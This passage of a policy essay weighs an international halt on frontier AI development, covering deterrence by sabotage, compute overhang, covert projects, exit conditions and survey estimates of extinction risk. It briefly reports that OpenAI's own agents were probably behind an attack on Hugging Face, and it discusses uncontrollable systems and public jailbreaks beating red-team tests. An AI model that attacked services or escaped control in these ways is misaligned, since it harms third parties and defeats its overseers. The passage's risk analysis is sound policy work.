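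These cases are better evidence about delay than about escalation. They suggest that bombing can set a programme back but can also drive the work into secrecy and end international inspections. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China had only a few bombs, but neither country attacked. No government has bombed the weapons programme of a major nuclear power to keep it from getting ahead, so nobody knows how such a power would respond to the bombing of a data centre.

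Data centres may also be quicker to replace than enrichment plants. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites estimates that the fastest-built frontier data centre took around four months to construct, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve. The chips would be harder to replace if a coalition controlled the supply. But copies of a half-trained model could survive elsewhere, so a strike might delay development by less than a year unless export controls were already working.

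### Deterrence without a treaty

States might attack one another's AI projects even if no treaty mentioned such attacks. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this possibility. They argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to achieving this, so each would hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

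A government would have a motive for sabotage whether or not it thought its rival could control a superintelligence, because a rival that kept control might dominate everyone else and one that lost it would put everyone in danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also comes from researchers at MIRI, suggests that such a standoff may be the default. It describes escalating measures, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects clearly and damage them.

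Wildeford and Delaney doubt that these conditions hold. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. A rival may miss a hidden project or misjudge what its model can do. The project's owner can rebuild a damaged site or move the work. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether superintelligence would bring dominance. A rival six months behind could perhaps steal the model, and submarines with nuclear missiles might still deter an attack.

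One defender of the strategy replied beneath their article that a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a usable red line. He expected such a project to run for months and to be visible from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues instead that reliable observation is harder than the strategy's proponents acknowledge. The July attack on Hugging Face gives the sceptics some support. OpenAI took several days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know far less than the company.

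Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the standoff could become more dangerous with time. If companies made their projects very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. Defenders reply that states should deliberately keep their projects vulnerable, for instance by not burying data centres. But if a rival government can easily sabotage a project, criminals can probably steal from it too, and they could take the weights of a dangerous model.

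In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that the impulse to sabotage exists anyway, and that the right measures could turn it into stable deterrence. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats MAIM as a plan to start attacking people. It is weaker as an argument for relying on deterrence alone, because most of the measures that would stabilize deterrence, such as agreed red lines and openness about large projects, are ones states would normally put in an agreement.

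### Is war likelier with an agreement?

MIRI's draft would supply some of what deterrence lacks, as a comparison on four points shows.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI sabotage with no treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A missile launch | None that states have agreed on | 10²⁴ FLOP, plus vaguer limits on research |
| A visible violation | Radar and satellites detect launches | Rivals may miss or misjudge a project | Inspectors watch declared sites, but hidden ones remain a problem |
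| A response that works | Retaliation would very probably get through | Owners can rebuild or move | Much the same, except that chips are harder to replace |
| Shared expectations | Each side knows what would follow | Mostly guesswork | Written rules, which bind only members |

An agreement that both the United States and China wanted would probably make war between them less likely. Each would know more about the other's projects and would respond to a suspicious power-meter reading with an inspection before resorting to a cyberattack. A race without an agreement would also be dangerous. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, "The Manhattan Trap", a game-theoretic paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, concludes that a race to superintelligence would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear race did. That conclusion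 depends on the payoffs they assume, but rivals who expected the winner to dominate the world seem unlikely to leave each other alone.

The danger could well increase for countries outside the agreement. Nobody now threatens to bomb India or Russia for training a large model, but Article XII would make that threat official policy, and other nuclear-armed states would have to decide whether to believe it. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who allied against an urgent common threat. The United States and the Soviet Union allied against Germany after it had invaded the Soviet Union, whereas a coalition against superintelligence would have to fight, if at all, before anyone had been attacked.

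The draft's low limits also create more possible violations than a high cap would. Article XII applies only to activities aimed at superintelligence, so it doesn't permit an attack on someone merely for owning 20 unregistered chips. But a hostile government could claim that almost any large computing project had that aim. The risk of war therefore depends more on how many nuclear-armed states stay outside the agreement, and how often its members have to act on doubtful evidence, than on whether an agreement exists.

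### A sudden jump when the limits end

Even if enforcement never leads to a military strike, a halt could make the eventual arrival of superintelligence more dangerous. One worry is compute overhang. MIRI's draft restricts large training runs, but factories could go on making chips to run existing models. When the limit ended, developers could use all those chips for training at once.

Suppose a halt lasts five years. The hardware available for a single run doubles each year, and, because most research has stopped, better methods make it only 1.2 times as effective each year. At the end, the largest possible run is more powerful than the largest one before the halt by a factor of

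2⁵ × 1.2⁵ ≈ 80.

Ordinary development would have taken about 20 months to make the same gain at 13.5-fold a year, the growth rate used earlier to estimate the effect of a slowdown. AI development would still be more than three years behind where it would have been without the halt. But developers could make 20 months of progress in one step, without building the intermediate models that might have shown them what was going wrong.

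The obvious answer is to raise the limit gradually, and Finke expects a series of small increases. This would work well if the halt ended by agreement, but if it collapsed in a dispute, each side would have a large stock of chips and a strong reason to use them before the other did. Finke notes that even with a planned ending, developers who were sure the limit would not be renewed could spend its last years preparing for its expiry. Similarly, when Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of 1936, its designers were already working on the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

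Members could shrink the overhang by limiting chip production as well as training, though they would then give up some safe uses of AI. Nobody has tested any of this, because no country has halted AI training and then resumed it. The risk of an overhang seems a weak reason to reject a halt, though it is a good reason to plan carefully how one would end.

### Work in secret or in worse hands

A ban would stop only those who obey it, and Scher and colleagues name two main threats to their proposed agreement: countries that never join and secret projects run by member governments. They admit that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a covert project build superintelligence and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. They also think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, so a ban could help create them.

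Whether displacement makes a halt worse than nothing depends on how much more dangerous the secret developer would be. Suppose open development is certain to produce a superintelligence, with a chance *a* of catastrophe, and that a secret project would carry a higher chance *b*. If the halt leaves a probability *q* that a secret project succeeds, it reduces the risk as long as

*q* × *b* < *a*, or *q* < *a* ÷ *b*.

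With *a* at 10 per cent and *b* at 50 per cent, the halt helps if it has less than a one-in-five chance of ending with a secret superintelligence. MIRI thinks that even careful companies would fail at alignment. If *a* is 80 per cent and *b* is 90 per cent, the halt helps unless a secret project is almost sure to build superintelligence. People who trust the leading companies should therefore worry much more about displacement than people who don't.

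A secret project would also be slower, because it would have fewer chips and a smaller pool of researchers, and it couldn't raise money from investors or learn from millions of customers. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a determined state can overcome such handicaps when nobody inspects it. But Soviet scientists were copying methods they largely understood, whereas a covert AI project would have to go beyond anything open companies had achieved.

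### Lost medicines and defences

Thierer argues that "saying no" has hidden costs, including lost products, slower growth and fewer jobs. He also quotes a scientist at Arizona State University who predicts that cultures that block technology will eventually be dominated by those that embrace it. A rule that covered every country would remove this danger, but only while every country followed it.

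Much of AI's benefit would continue during a short halt, because MIRI's draft exempts medicine and other narrow uses. The exemptions are less reassuring for a halt lasting decades, because nobody can say which discoveries need a general-purpose system. Officials deciding what to allow would also be more likely to lose their jobs for approving something dangerous than for blocking research that would have led to a cure.

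Bostrom, whose earlier work supplied many of the arguments for caution, has recently given much more weight to the harm of waiting. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe may often be worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

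A simplified version of the argument shows where it leads. Let *P*₁ be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, and *P*₂ the chance if they wait. Let *d* be the share of people now alive who will die during the wait. If survivors gain so much extra life that the years of waiting hardly count, waiting is better for people now alive when

(1 − *d*)(1 − *P*₂) > 1 − *P*₁.

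About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If *P*₁ is 20 per cent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, which a year of serious safety research could plausibly do. Over a 40-year delay, about a quarter of the people alive today would die at the same death rate, and the true share would be higher because they would be getting older. With *P*₁ at 20 per cent, no reduction in risk could make up for those deaths. If *P*₁ is 50 per cent, even a 40-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 32 per cent.

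This is a serious argument against a halt lasting decades, but it rests on two large assumptions. The first is that an aligned superintelligence would greatly extend the lives of people alive when it arrived, which nobody can know. The second is that people who haven't been born can be left out. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a 40-year delay would only postpone the benefits, so anyone who gives future people much weight will accept a far longer delay. On that view, the delay would be an existential catastrophe only if it never ended or if it left humanity without a defence it needed against some other disaster.

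### A ban that never ends

Unlike some people, MIRI doesn't want to rule out any kind of AI forever, but its draft agreement would let either the United States or China keep the ban in force after the original reason for it had gone. A government might do so because its companies had fallen behind, or because the existing order suited it. The draft calls for a review conference every three years, but the other members could only make recommendations.

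Permanence is a very demanding condition, though. If a treaty has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, which is a good record by historical standards, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. A ban would have to become much more durable than any treaty so far before it threatened humanity's long-term future.

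Critics of an indefinite pause think the main danger lies in trying to make it last. They argue that a single defector would defeat the pause, so as training got cheaper, it could survive only under an authority able to coerce everyone, much like a world government. Those who take this possibility seriously point out that governments have greatly expanded their reach over the last two centuries, and that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. Others think such a global state is extremely unlikely.

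If a worldwide coercive authority is that unlikely, so is a permanent ban, and the more realistic danger is that the halt collapses and leaves an overhang. If such an authority is feasible, both stagnation and the lasting tyranny that critics fear become possible. MIRI's proposed limits on research would postpone the problem, perhaps for a long time, but not remove it, because nobody expects them to stop all progress.

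### Deciding how a halt should end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at how comparable treaties on weapons and the environment deal with their own ending. None of them sets out criteria that would end the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most simply explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. He thinks an AI agreement needs something better, and judges the possible conditions by how well they would track the real risk, how easily members could verify them, how much sovereignty they would leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. His ratings on the first three include these:

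| Condition for easing the limits | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Simple conditions for ending a ban can be unreliable. A ban with a fixed end date would expire whether or not AI had become safer. If the ban instead ended after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could deliberately cause one. A lack of incidents under strict limits would also be little evidence of what might happen without them.

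Progress in safety is a better guide, but it is hard to define. For example, members could keep the limits in place until skilled testers cannot trick an AI model into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for some 3,000 hours in total, without any of them succeeding in all ten trial tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Members who had relied on the earlier test would have lifted the limits too soon.

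Nobody yet knows the right conditions for safely resuming AI development, so Finke recommends limiting it for five years while a new organisation works them out. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, whereas MIRI's draft requires twelve. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on cuts, but his restrictions would apply from the first day.

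The plan deals most directly with the risk of a permanent ban, because keeping the limits would require a fresh decision. It reduces the loss of medicines only by making a short halt more likely, and the restrictions could still last for decades if members accepted strict conditions. The withdrawal clause partly addresses displacement, but it doesn't help with projects that nobody has discovered. Finke chose four months so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began building a frontier data centre, and says he wouldn't include the clause if no such country existed.

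The plan could reduce compute overhang or make it worse. If the members accept the organisation's conditions, they can raise the limits in steps. If they don't, any member that wants to race can end all the restrictions at once by refusing an extension, when data centres would already hold five or more years of new chips. A safer default would be to raise the limits slowly on a published schedule whenever the members failed to agree. A country that wanted to race would then gain less by blocking a deal, and the others would have some warning of each increase.

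## Weighing the risk removed against the risk added

Careful exit terms, narrow powers and joint inspections would make a halt safer, but even a fairly safe halt could be worse than none. That depends on five quantities. Nobody knows any of them well, but putting them in one formula shows which disagreements matter most.

### A simple comparison

Let *p*₀ be the total existential risk if governments don't attempt a control regime. If they do attempt one, let *s* be the chance that it holds. The risk is then *p*₁ if it holds and *pf* if it fails, counting only how the regime changes the danger from AI itself. Finally, let *r* be the risk that the attempt adds through tyranny, war or stagnation, net of the same dangers on the default path. The attempt lowers total risk when

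*s* × *p*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *pf* + *r* < *p*₀.

All the figures have to cover the same period, such as the rest of this century. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a probability of extinction means little without its time span and assumptions. Adding the risks together gives a good approximation only when they are small. Independent risks of 7 and 3 per cent combine to about 9.8 per cent rather than 10, because addition double-counts the cases in which both would occur.

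For illustration, suppose that *p*₀ is 10 per cent, *p*₁ is 2 per cent and *pf* is 12 per cent. A failed attempt is worse than no attempt here because it might leave a compute overhang or push the work into secret projects. If the regime has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the total risk is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 + *r* = 7 + *r* per cent,

so the attempt is worthwhile if *r* is below 3 percentage points. If *s* is only 20 per cent, the AI terms already add up to 10 per cent, and any added risk makes the attempt a loss. Between these cases, every ten points on the chance of holding justify one more point of added risk.

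MIRI's reply to the fear of tyranny implies that *r* could be negative, because an unregulated race might itself lead to a permanent dictatorship. If *r* is −1 point, the total at *s* = 20 per cent falls to 9 per cent, which makes the regime worth trying even though it will probably fail.

But a regime that collapses early may not prevent any dictatorship, and it may leave some surveillance powers behind. Suppose a regime removes 2 points of tyranny risk if it holds and adds 1 point if it fails. At *s* = 20 per cent, *r* is then 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = +0.4 points, and the attempt is again a net loss. At 50 per cent, *r* is −0.5. MIRI's reply is therefore strongest for a regime that already has a good chance of holding.

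The assumption that failure makes things worse is also disputable. A halt that broke down after five years might have given safety researchers extra time. If that brought *pf* down to 8 per cent, the attempt would be worthwhile at *s* = 20 per cent as long as *r* was below 3.2 points. Someone who argues that governments shouldn't try because a regime would probably fail therefore also needs a reason to think that failure would leave people worse off.

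### Why effectiveness and danger are linked

The formula treats *s* and *r* as separate numbers, but the same design choices affect both. A weak regime may have drawbacks but offer no protection, because only careful developers obey it. The powers that would ensure compliance, such as custody of the chips or the right to bomb a data centre, are also the ones most open to abuse. The table compares three regimes using invented values of *s* and *r* and the other numbers from the example.

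| Regime | *s* | *r* (points) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% |
| Weak: limits without inspectors | 20% | 0.5 | 10.5% |
| Moderate: tracked chips and joint inspections of large data centres | 50% | 1 | 8% |
| Strong: pooled compute, monitored researchers and military enforcement | 80% | 5 | 9% |

On these figures the moderate regime is best, and the strong one is still better than no regime. The ranking changes if AI is more dangerous. With *p*₀, *p*₁ and *pf* three times as high, the risk is 30 per cent with no regime, 22 per cent with the moderate one and 17 per cent with the strong one. People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore favour harsh powers while still taking the risk of tyranny seriously.

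If AI is much less dangerous, a regime is harder to justify. If each of the three AI risks is a tenth as large, a regime with an even chance of holding can add at most 0.3 percentage points of risk before it adds more than it removes. That is about the size of 80,000 Hours' rough estimate for stable totalitarianism from all causes over the next century. Someone with Thierer's view of the danger has good reason to reject a regime even if it would only slightly increase the chance of war.

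Good design can raise *s* without raising *r*, at least up to a point. For example, counting chips at the factory makes cheating harder without giving anyone a new way to rule. Some measures may even lower *r*, as when a quick inspection settles a suspicion that might otherwise have led to a military strike.

Acting early also helps. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI hardware will spread and its supply chain bottlenecks will loosen. A regime that started late would need more intrusive powers to have the same chance of holding.

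Beyond that point the trade-off seems hard to avoid, because the last increases in *s* would probably come from following researchers, searching private property or threatening force. Sharing control among more countries would limit abuse, but giving each country a veto would also slow the response to a violation. In the example, a power that raises *s* by five points is worth having only if it adds less than half a point to *r*, and officials would have to judge each power separately.

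### What expert surveys have found

Surveys come closer to measuring *p*₀ than any of the other four quantities. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest round, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 of the responses. Respondents put the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent.

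In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the same question, which asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median's rise from 5 to 10 per cent may reflect a small change of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The mean rose by only about two points.

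The wording doesn't seem to explain the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that in 2023 the group randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the question, and the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent. The low response rate is a bigger concern, because people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

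Self-selected samples can give very different answers. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience's mean answer to a similar question about "unimpeded" AI development was 50.5 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. The interviews' organisers admit that they recruited people through their own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

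*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people giving these estimates don't all mean the same thing by "doom", and their answers depend heavily on how they expect institutions to respond.

That dependence makes the surveys an imperfect guide to *p*₀, which assumes no regime. Suppose a researcher answers 10 per cent but expects a 25 per cent chance of an effective regime that would cut the risk to 2 per cent. Her estimate without a regime must be

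(10 − 0.25 × 2) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 12.7 per cent.

Few people state the assumptions behind their estimates of extinction risk. Marcus Williams of OpenAI is an exception. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that he put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. This is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, and it is far above the survey medians.

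Some experts doubt that such numbers mean much. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the stronger objection that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Her objection is fair, but it applies equally to predictions that an AI treaty would lead to permanent tyranny. The surveys are useful evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that its probability is 10 per cent.

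### The missing estimates

Two studies come closer to comparing a world with restraint to one without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a panel's forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

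These figures happen to match *p*₁ and *p*₀ in the example but don't confirm them. A disaster that killed 10 per cent of people would leave more than seven billion survivors, so it would be existential only if something further happened. Slow progress is also different from a regime, because it could come from technical difficulties in a world without inspectors, secret projects or a stock of idle chips.

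The other study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. One of the five was the centralisation of power, which suggests that ordinary safeguards might do less to prevent tyranny than many other dangers. But a "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, far below an existential disaster, and the mitigations did not amount to a worldwide treaty.

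No comparable survey seems to exist for *s* or *r*. One reason is that *s* is specific to a particular treaty, so respondents would need to know its limits, members and penalties. Machine-learning researchers would also be the wrong people to ask about much of this, since the answer depends on diplomats, spies and chip engineers. The closest forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. It is little help in judging whether China and the United States could keep a treaty for decades.

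*r* is even harder to estimate, because it is the difference between two risks that nobody has measured. If the risk of tyranny, war and stagnation is between 1 and 5 per cent with a regime and between 1 and 5 per cent without one, *r* could be anywhere from −4 to +4 points. In the example, that range is wide enough to change the verdict at either value of *s*, 20 or 50 per cent. Caplan's figures and those from 80,000 Hours don't narrow the range, since neither set isolates the effect of a treaty. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how to weigh the need for strong international institutions against the danger that someone will capture them.

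Forecasters could start by estimating the chance of nuclear war by 2050 if the United States and China sign a specified treaty, and the chance if they don't. Comparing the two estimates could be misleading, because governments would be most likely to sign after a frightening accident or during a dangerous race. The estimated risk might then be higher with a treaty than without one, even if the treaty was reducing the risk.

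### Acting on disputed numbers

Governments that wait for agreement accept the default path in the meantime. Averaging the competing estimates gives a few high ones a large influence, which is why the mean in the AI Impacts survey is nearly twice the median. Likewise, in an average of estimates of *r*, one adviser who expects a treaty to cause a world war can outweigh several who don't. Planning for the worst case doesn't help governments choose either, because an existential catastrophe could happen with or without regulation.

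Another approach is to decide how much risk is tolerable, as Scher and colleagues do when they reject even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of national security professionals, a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. An intolerable risk is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that a given treaty would be tolerable. With *s* at 50 per cent and *r* at 2 points, the attempt in the example would leave a total risk of 9 per cent, which is hardly more acceptable than 10 per cent.

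It is more useful to reduce the uncertainties that could change the decision. Suppose *r* is 2 points and *s* is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent, depending on whether verification works. Governments that commit now face an average risk of 9 per cent. If they first run a trial that shows whether verification works, they can go ahead when *s* is 80 per cent, for a total risk of 6 per cent, and otherwise stay at 10 per cent. The trial therefore lowers the average risk by one point, to 8 per cent.

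Waiting for the results also adds risk. If enough chips spread during the delay to lower the better value of *s* from 80 to 70 per cent, the average would rise to 8.5 per cent and half the benefit would be lost. If the extra time also created a 0.5 per cent chance that someone would build an uncontrollable system, the rest would be lost too. How long a trial can safely last therefore depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, which is also in dispute.

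This is a strong argument for steps that governments can reverse and that improve their chances of success as they learn. A chip registry would test whether states can track hardware and make a later treaty easier to verify. American and Chinese inspectors could practise on a few volunteer data centres without limiting what anyone trains. If the methods failed, governments could close the programme after losing some money and perhaps a few secrets. Staged adoption makes sense even to people who disagree about *p*₀, provided each stage needs a new decision and the exit conditions are clear.

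Some steps are much harder to undo, such as releasing a model's weights or bombing another country's data centre. Merging the world's computing power under one organisation might be reversible in principle, but not in practice if the organisation refused to give it back. Such steps need much better evidence about *s* and *r* than a registry does. Permitting an unrestricted race is also hard to reverse if it produces a system that nobody can switch off, so governments that choose to do nothing need equally good evidence.
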